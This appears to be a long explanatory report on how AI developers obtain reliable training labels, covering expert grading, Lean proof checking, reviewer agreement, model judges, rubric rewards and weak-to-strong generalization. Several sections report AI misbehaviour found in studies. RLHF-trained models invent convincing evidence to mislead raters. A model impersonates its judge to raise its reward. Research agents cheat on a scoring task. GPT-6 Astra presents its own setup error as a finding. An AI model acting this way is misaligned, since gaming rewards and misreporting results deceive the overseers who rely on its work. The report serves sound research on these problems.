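This took more than 40 hours per problem on average, more than 120 times the 20 minutes assumed earlier for one expert verdict. The whole set required at least 2,840 hours. At the $170 an hour that recruiters offered condensed matter specialists in 2026, those hours would cost about $480,000. But once a problem is finished, the program can grade any number of attempts at almost no cost.

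The program checks only the final answer, so it can't detect unsound reasoning. To reduce the role of luck, the problems require answers that are hard to guess, such as long formulas or numbers with several decimals, and avoid simple values that are common in physics, such as 0 or 1/2. An otherwise correct derivation with one wrong sign would still get no credit. The method also works only for problems that a physicist has already solved.

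Authors and reviewers revised each problem until they were satisfied with it. The finished set therefore shows how much time they needed to remove the ambiguity from a problem that one of them understood very well, but not how often physicists disagree about unfamiliar work.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can use a program to check a proof even when the result is new. The most popular tool is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can verify every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

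On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers included any. Lean rejects a proof with a sign error because the next step no longer follows. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the remaining papers without code are correct, since few people are qualified to check each one and careful reading takes time.

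Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. If a programmer writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the statement becomes false, because natural numbers in Lean include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept the false statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

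For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The code covers a corollary, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right, but not the full conjecture.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work when it relies on new definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the post's author hadn't met anybody who had checked all of them carefully. Having Lean check the proof can also require a large computer. When Anthropic asked the author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's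 Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. The code compiled on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Experts still do much less work this way than if they read every proof. A specialist who confirms the definitions and the statement can let Lean check the rest, even if the proof is thousands of pages long. AI has also made the Lean code much easier to write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

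Some Lean experts don't want mathematics to be formalized as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort but warn that a badly managed one would probably do lasting damage.

A checked proof gives a developer a cheap and very reliable label. The developer can use it to reward a model for proving something that no person has proved, which neither GPQA nor CritPt allows.

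### Why physics has no such checker

Lean could also check much of the mathematics in a physics paper once someone had written the paper's assumptions as definitions, but not whether those assumptions describe the world.

One of the steps in CritPt's published example shows the difference. Quantum computers store information in units called qubits, and operations on pairs of qubits sometimes go wrong. The step asks how closely a state prepared with two such operations matches the intended one, a measure called fidelity. The problem specifies that each operation fails with probability $p$ and that 15 kinds of error are equally likely. Three of the 15 happen to leave this state unchanged, so the fidelity is

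$$F = \left(1 - \frac{12}{15}p\right)^2.$$

With $p$ = 1%, the fidelity is 98.4%. A program can check this answer because the problem fixes the assumptions. In a real machine, some errors are more common than others. The fidelity would be 98.0% if only the 12 harmful kinds occurred, and 100% if only the three harmless kinds did. Somebody has to measure the machine to find out how common each kind is, because a proof can't establish that.

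Physicists also use approximations, which are false if taken literally. The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation simplifies the equation of motion by assuming small swings. If the pendulum starts 60 degrees from the vertical, the true time is about 7% longer. That error hardly matters for a playground swing, but it would put a clock off by more than an hour and a half a day. Lean could verify that the formula follows from the simplified equation. Whether the simplification is good enough depends on its use, so CritPt's physicists had to set the permitted error for each problem.

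Errors are harder to estimate in a material with huge numbers of interacting electrons. Nobody can solve the full equations exactly, so physicists choose which interactions to leave out. Two competent physicists may choose differently and reach different conclusions, even if neither makes an algebraic mistake.

Experiments can settle some of these disputes, but people have to interpret the results. Guo and colleagues explain that in high-temperature superconductivity, some reproducible findings appear to contradict each other because existing theories can't accommodate them all. Physicists also have to work out whether an effect belongs to one sample, one family of materials or all of them. A single measurement therefore rarely works as a label the way a checked proof does.

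### Whether a direction is worth pursuing

Even in mathematics, where software can check proofs, researchers rely on one another's opinions to judge whether a theorem was worth proving. The best data on the consistency of such opinions come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

In 2014, the NeurIPS organizers sent about 10% of submissions (170 of 1,678) to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each paper had at least three reviewers and a more senior researcher who oversaw the process. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compares the results. The two committees made different acceptance decisions on 43 of the 166 papers compared from 2014 (25.9%), and on 23.0% of those from 2021.

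Those rates look low, but committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so kappa is more informative. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | about 0.35 |

In 2021, the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers. If each accepted the same share, then 11.5% of all papers were accepted by the first committee and rejected by the second. Each committee would then have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees' kappas are slightly lower than the 0.37 for physicians in HealthBench, even though each decision combined several opinions.

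Some of this inconsistency arises because many submissions are close to the cutoff for acceptance, where a small difference in opinion changes the decision. Two committees could agree about which papers are excellent and which are hopeless and still disagree about a quarter of all submissions. A developer could get more reliable labels by using only clear cases, but would lose the judgments that are hardest to obtain elsewhere.

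The NeurIPS reviewers also had an advantage over someone choosing a research direction, because they could read the finished paper with its results. Si and colleagues tested how experts judge ideas before there is a paper to read. They first had experts in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 compared with 4.84 for ideas from human experts, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

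In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that Si and colleagues had assigned to them at random. Other experts then reviewed the completed projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
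| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, experts expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the human ones (6.00 compared with 4.83). Afterward, the human ideas scored slightly higher (4.78 compared with 4.13), but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the model's early lead disappeared. The models that wrote the ideas are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are.

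The study is more informative about the judges. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the experiments. The model generated about 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, and an automatic ranking picked the top ones. Such a search can favor ideas that read well over ideas that work, just as a planner can exploit a classifier's mistakes. Training a model on experts' ratings of proposals could strengthen this tendency.

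Waiting for the results and using those as labels instead would require a whole research project for each label. One trial per idea is also noisy, because a good idea can fail if the person testing it lacks the right skills. Researchers in natural language processing can run most of their experiments on a computer, but a physicist may have to grow a new crystal to test an idea about superconductors, or wait decades for a new accelerator to test one about elementary particles.

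## Stretching scarce human labels with model judges and rubrics

A specialist can judge only a few examples an hour. Developers therefore have people judge a small number of examples, or write criteria or principles, and use language models to judge the rest. How well this works depends on how many human judgments the models need as a guide, and on whether those judgments can correct the models' mistakes.

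### How 100,000 human labels became 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues, whose annotators' labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, used about 100,000 of them to sort through 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. The public pairs already had labels, but of unknown quality. The team calls labels from people "gold" and labels from language models "silver". The first stage of their method ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

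1. A language model writes notes on each pair. They cover the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what users would want from an answer, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Annotators correct the notes and label a small set of pairs. They have to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They may consult language models but must make the final decision themselves.
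3. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and the team tests it on the gold ones.
4. A program finds gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked collection.
5. For each retrieved pair, the program looks up similar gold pairs and puts them in a prompt as examples. Several language models then label the pair more than once each, and the program combines their answers.

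Step 4 concentrates the work where the reward model is weak. If the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of $p$, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs. One that it gets right with 60% confidence brings in four, and one that it gets right with 95% confidence brings in only one.

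The second stage involves no people. If the reward model gives a pair's existing label a probability above 50%, the pair stays in the dataset unchanged. Otherwise, language models label it again, using similar gold pairs as examples. Another filter keeps a pair only if its existing label matches the prediction of a separate reward model trained only on gold labels, and also matches the judgment of either the main reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without relabeling.

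Liu and colleagues kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs, or about 260 for every human label. Their best reward model trained on this set has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. Adding discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped raised the average to 88.6, which means many of the original labels must have been the wrong way round.

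The figure of 260 overstates how productive the human labels were, because most of the work was choosing among existing labels. The filter also favors pairs whose winner the reward model could already predict, and labels for those pairs add little new information.

### What this says about volume

In an experiment with an early version of the collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to the training data, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one they started with. But in a training run on 16 million filtered pairs, the model passed the previous best open model after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. That many pairs spread over the 15-trillion-token corpus from the cost estimates would be one label for every 52 million tokens.

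This is strong evidence that the number of labels is a poor measure of progress. A developer who bought 12 million careless labels at Skywork's prices would have spent $1.2 million to $8.4 million with no benefit. But adding more labels still helped once the labels were good. The reward model kept improving as the team added filtered pairs, and it improved most in the second stage, which added the most data.

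Collecting only the 290,000 pairs wouldn't have avoided the work of the full process either, because building the filter that selected them took eight rounds of human labeling. The experiment also concerns reward models for chatbots, so it doesn't test whether a model would absorb values more deeply if it were trained on billions of verdicts during pretraining.

In further experiments, limited to the first round, the average score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models filtered them without human examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that their model judges may have been too weak, and stronger ones might do better today.

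The information and tools the annotators had mattered as much as their being human. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. With model-written notes they raised it by 1.1, and with notes, search engines and AI assistants by 3.2. A person who only reads two answers and clicks on one is therefore not much better than a model, so the low end of the price range, ten cents for ten seconds' work, looks like poor value.

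Skywork's team could use this method because its annotators could settle most questions by searching the web or running code. In medicine or physics, someone still has to supply the gold labels.

### Turning criteria into rewards

Rubrics make expert knowledge reusable in a different way, because one set of criteria can score any number of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

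$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues sorted criteria into four types and gave them weights of 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (avoiding a common mistake).

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) for full correction. Correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, though, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq. Suppose one reply does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq, while another recommends 150 and explains the risk but shows no calculation.

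| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Reply recommending 780 | Reply recommending 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
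| Doesn't overlook the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

Even when every criterion in a rubric is sensible, a weighted sum can give the higher reward to a reply that recommends five times the safe dose, because the reply's good arithmetic makes up for the dangerous recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Such a judge can treat an overdose as disqualifying, but the developer no longer knows how much each criterion counted.

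### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write theirs. They built two training sets, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, with about 20,000 questions each. Working from each question's reference answer, GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. The two sets contain about 305,000 criteria, more than six times as many as HealthBench.

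The reference answers are meant to substitute for an expert, but some contain very little expertise. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference is just one sentence with the answer ethanol. The model wrote seven criteria from this, so at least six came from the question or from the model's own knowledge. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The model copied the word into a criterion and gave that criterion almost as much weight as the one for the correct answer.

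Even so, training on the rubrics worked. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with versions whose judge scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains. For a closer comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

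| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer were about as useful as those the physicians wrote. A developer could therefore ask physicians for good answers, which they write every day, and have a model write the rubrics. Without reference answers, though, the model-written rubrics lost most of their advantage.

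The HealthBench gains may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, which is a better check because the correctness of a multiple-choice answer doesn't depend on a judge.

### When the same judge gives different verdicts

The bicarbonate rubric also has an ambiguous criterion. The full wording of the criterion about showing the calculation requires the steps to come before "noting the adjusted dose for safety". The reply that recommends 780 mEq shows every step but never adjusts the dose. A judge could reasonably mark the criterion as met or unmet, and marking it unmet lowers the reply's reward from 0.51 to 0.38. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same judge may give different answers on different runs.

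*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, measured how often this happens and found that more than 40% of the criteria were unstable while a model trained on HealthBench. Training compares responses to the same question, so an unstable criterion can favor one response only because of a lucky verdict.

Their remedy is to have the judge repeat each verdict five times. For each criterion, a program then separates two kinds of variation: differences between responses, which training can learn from, and differences between verdicts on the same response, which are noise. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the share of variation in the average of $K$ verdicts that reflects real differences between responses is

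$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}.$$

This is the earlier formula for averaged physician ratings, rearranged. With $\phi = 0.2$, real differences account for only 20% of the variation in a single verdict, but 56% of the variation in an average of five. The program drops a criterion from the reward if real differences are unlikely to account for at least half of the variation. It keeps a criterion when there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can protect criteria they consider too important to lose.

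Dropping the unstable criteria raised average scores on five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professions by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. The comparison models also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gain came from the filter, not the additional verdicts. Using seven verdicts required 40% more judging than using five and helped very little.

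The method would be impractical with human judges. Yin and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question, and a HealthBench conversation has a median of 11 criteria. At five verdicts per criterion for each response, a question with 11 criteria needs 880 verdicts, which would take a physician almost 15 hours at one minute per verdict.

A simpler way to get stable verdicts is to have the judge always give its most probable answer. When Yin and colleagues tried this, the judge's agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with letting it reason at length. Stable verdicts are evidently not always accurate, and a filter for stability will keep a criterion that the judge gets wrong every time.

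Yin and colleagues compared the filtered signal with the views of three experts, on 100 samples from each of two benchmarks. Agreement was above 95%, which was 11 to 26 percentage points higher than without the filter. That is surprisingly high, since HealthBench's physicians agreed with each other only 77.5% of the time. This may be because the filter tends to drop the criteria that physicians also dispute, such as whether a warning was specific enough. If so, the reward is cleaner partly because it leaves out some of the hardest questions in medicine.

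### Judging principles instead of cases

Rubrics still need a reference answer or an expert for every question. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, needs people only to agree on a short list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. In the original procedure, a model first criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and trained on the improved versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices became preference labels for a reward model.

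*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness, while a model provided those for harmlessness. Later researchers replaced the reward model with a language model that scored responses during training. This avoids relying on a reward model to extrapolate beyond its training data.

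By 2026, leading laboratories were using written principles to train their models. In January, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI has trained reasoning models with a judge model that has access to the company's written safety rules. Tencent's work on rubrics applies the same division of labor to individual questions.

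Discussing a list of principles takes far less human time than labeling passages. If 100 people spent an hour discussing each of 50 principles, that would take 5,000 hours, while labeling 30 billion passages would take at least 83 million. People can also read and debate a list of principles in public, which they can't do with billions of labels.

But people who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it, as the physicians did with HealthBench's written criteria. With AI feedback, a model applies the principle to each specific case, such as someone reporting chest tightness, and the people who wrote the principle may never see that case.

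### How closely model judges match experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest published comparisons between a model judge and experts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, from nursing to engineering. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built a grader from GPT-5.

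A verdict counted as 1 if the model's work won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement was 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the grader and an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the gap is only about five percentage points.

That makes the grader look closer to an expert than it probably is, because random verdicts would already agree about half the time. Under the earlier assumptions about raters' mistakes, 70.8% agreement between experts means each is right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. The grader would then make roughly 45% more mistakes than an expert. These figures also exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they required internet access.

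The grader may still be a good bargain for a developer who needs many labels, since it costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. The more serious problem is that it agreed with experts less often when it judged work by strong OpenAI models, which are closely related to it. Experts also agreed less with one another about strong models, because good work is harder to tell apart, but the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and experts' agreement with one another was larger for OpenAI's models than for others. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to evidence that models favor their own answers, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

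Other research supports that explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work finding that models favor their own judgments, and those of models in the same family, even after researchers account for quality. In a hiring experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written over those written by people, even when the content was equally good.

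Epoch AI found the same tendency when testing models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Hand grading put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 17 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks.

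An example from October suggests how a model can miss errors in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model judge that missed the same error would probably have praised the finding.

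### What a few hundred expert ratings can fix

A surprisingly small amount of expert data can reduce some of these weaknesses. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge for subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where nobody can look up the right answer. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred ratings that experts had given to critiques of arguments, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (excellent).

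The judge assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.5 for 8, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 2, the rating is 6.5. The training target is a bell-shaped spread of probability around the expert's rating, so training penalizes small errors less than large ones. If the target were only the average, a judge could match a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

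Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, at ranking critiques as the experts did. A longer run on only 262 critiques did better, cutting the ranking error on one test set from 0.111 to 0.053.

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques written by models. On one test set, the untrained judge gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, both shares were zero. The untrained judge may have given high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the reasoning was poor. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because other model judges had helped select the critiques for the dataset, which left bad ones that such judges tend to overrate.

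The trained judge did about as well when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorized phrases. It could still rely on other superficial features that survive rewording. The researchers expect this to be a major problem if anyone trains a model to score well with the judge, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. A few hundred ratings are enough to teach a judge about the bad critiques experts have seen, but not about those no model has written yet.

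### Why copying a judge keeps its errors

A judge's random mistakes cancel out over many verdicts, as they do over many votes, so a model that learns from the verdicts can become more accurate than the judge. Errors in the same direction add up instead, and can make the model less accurate than the judge.

Suppose that on 90% of questions, a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time. On the other 10%, something such as a confident tone misleads it, and it picks the better answer only 30% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of its verdicts learns these percentages and gives the higher score to whichever answer the judge usually prefers.

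| Type of question | Share of questions | Judge is right | Reward model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% of the time | Always |
| Misleading | 10% | 30% of the time | Never |
| **All** | **100%** | **75% of the time** | **90% of the time** |

The reward model is 90% accurate overall, compared with 75% for the judge, but on the misleading questions it always makes an error that the judge made only most of the time. More verdicts from the same judge would only increase its confidence in the error. A language model trained to earn high rewards from it will then learn to sound confident on exactly these questions.

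Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues combined several language models for this reason. But models learn from much the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output. By the earlier formula for dependent judgments, five judges whose verdicts correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains why using the same model to answer and to judge is even worse. To check an answer, a judge in effect answers the question again and compares the results. If the same model wrote the original answer, it will probably repeat any mistake and mark the answer correct.

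Models that share an error need outside information to correct it, such as from an experiment, a proof checker or a person who knows better. A small amount can be enough if it covers a case the models get wrong. If the error affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 expert-labeled questions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Skywork's retrieval step could then find similar cases and relabel them using the expert's verdict as an example.

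A gold label can expose a model judge's mistake only if the expert recognizes the mistake and reached the verdict independently. Skywork's annotators were allowed to consult language models, and a physician who asks a chatbot before labeling its answer may accept the chatbot's error. The gold label and the judge's verdict would then agree, so the error would not trigger further retrieval.

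## Training where no reliable expert judgment is available

Model judges and rubrics let developers apply human judgments to more examples, but on some questions nobody can give a reliable judgment. Physicists still don't agree on why copper oxides superconduct at such high temperatures, and no programmer can tell whether a million lines of unfamiliar code are safe to run just by reading them. If a developer paid for more judgments on such questions, the raters would be guessing.

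Training on unreliable verdicts can make a model worse. A model can get more approval by giving better answers or by making wrong answers look right. Raters who can't tell the difference reward both equally, and making a wrong answer look right is often easier than giving a better one.

### Models that learned to look right

For the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers got a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a small language model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take 15. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run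 it on their own tests.

Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
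| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than random guessing. After RLHF, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the earlier version's were sometimes contradictory. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could pass every one of the three to five tests that a student wrote.

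These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the training setup. On the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the argument, without the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading setups, accuracy rose along with the reward. But they had also switched to a different model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy didn't fall when they removed the text again, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. They didn't repeat the part with human raters. Wen and colleagues reply that people with little time can't check long articles either.

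The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model has usually seen the material it is asked about. It is better evidence about questions that neither the model nor the judge can answer, where training can only teach the model to persuade.

Later studies have found similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of its tests, empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims also became more common. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed the same problem in a commercial product.

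The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style problems with a smaller model as its only judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The trained model learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

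### Training on what people can judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a model for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers can train it on easier work and trust that the skill carries over, or they can break the judgment into parts that people can handle.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether skill carries over by using a small model in place of the fallible human:

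1. A small model trains on correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new examples, mistakes included, and a large pretrained model trains on those labels.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, to show how well it could have done.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

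If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tests when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. With an added training term that rewarded it for sticking to its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, student models recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and over 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. Students did worst at predicting which response people prefer, the task closest to value judgments, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

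A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already knows a lot from pretraining. The labels only have to indicate which task to do, and the supervisor's mistakes are often harder to learn than the task. This advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that perfectly fits an unlimited number of weak labels will copy every mistake and do no better than its supervisor. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy began to fall before the student had seen all the data once. Collecting unreliable labels at pretraining scale could therefore be a disadvantage.

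The experiment is also easier than the real problem because GPT-4 had already learned from many good human answers in its pretraining text. A model may have no such knowledge to draw out about a question that nobody has answered.

Newer results are mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the student and supervisor are closer in size, which suggests that increasing model size in many small steps works better than in one large step.

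AI agents achieved the best score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning known methods on a preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, adds that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could be chance.

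Reaching 0.97 also depended on having known answers to score against. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the true labels. Nobody could build such a server for questions without known answers. Even with the server, some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they understood the problems.

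Another approach is to use reliable labels, but only for easy cases. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions worked almost as well on hard ones as training on hard questions did. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this more finely. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, so that

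$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta - \beta).$$

A model whose ability is one unit below a question's difficulty answers correctly about 27% of the time. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels. It helped less on more distant levels, and sometimes the model did worse than it had before this training.

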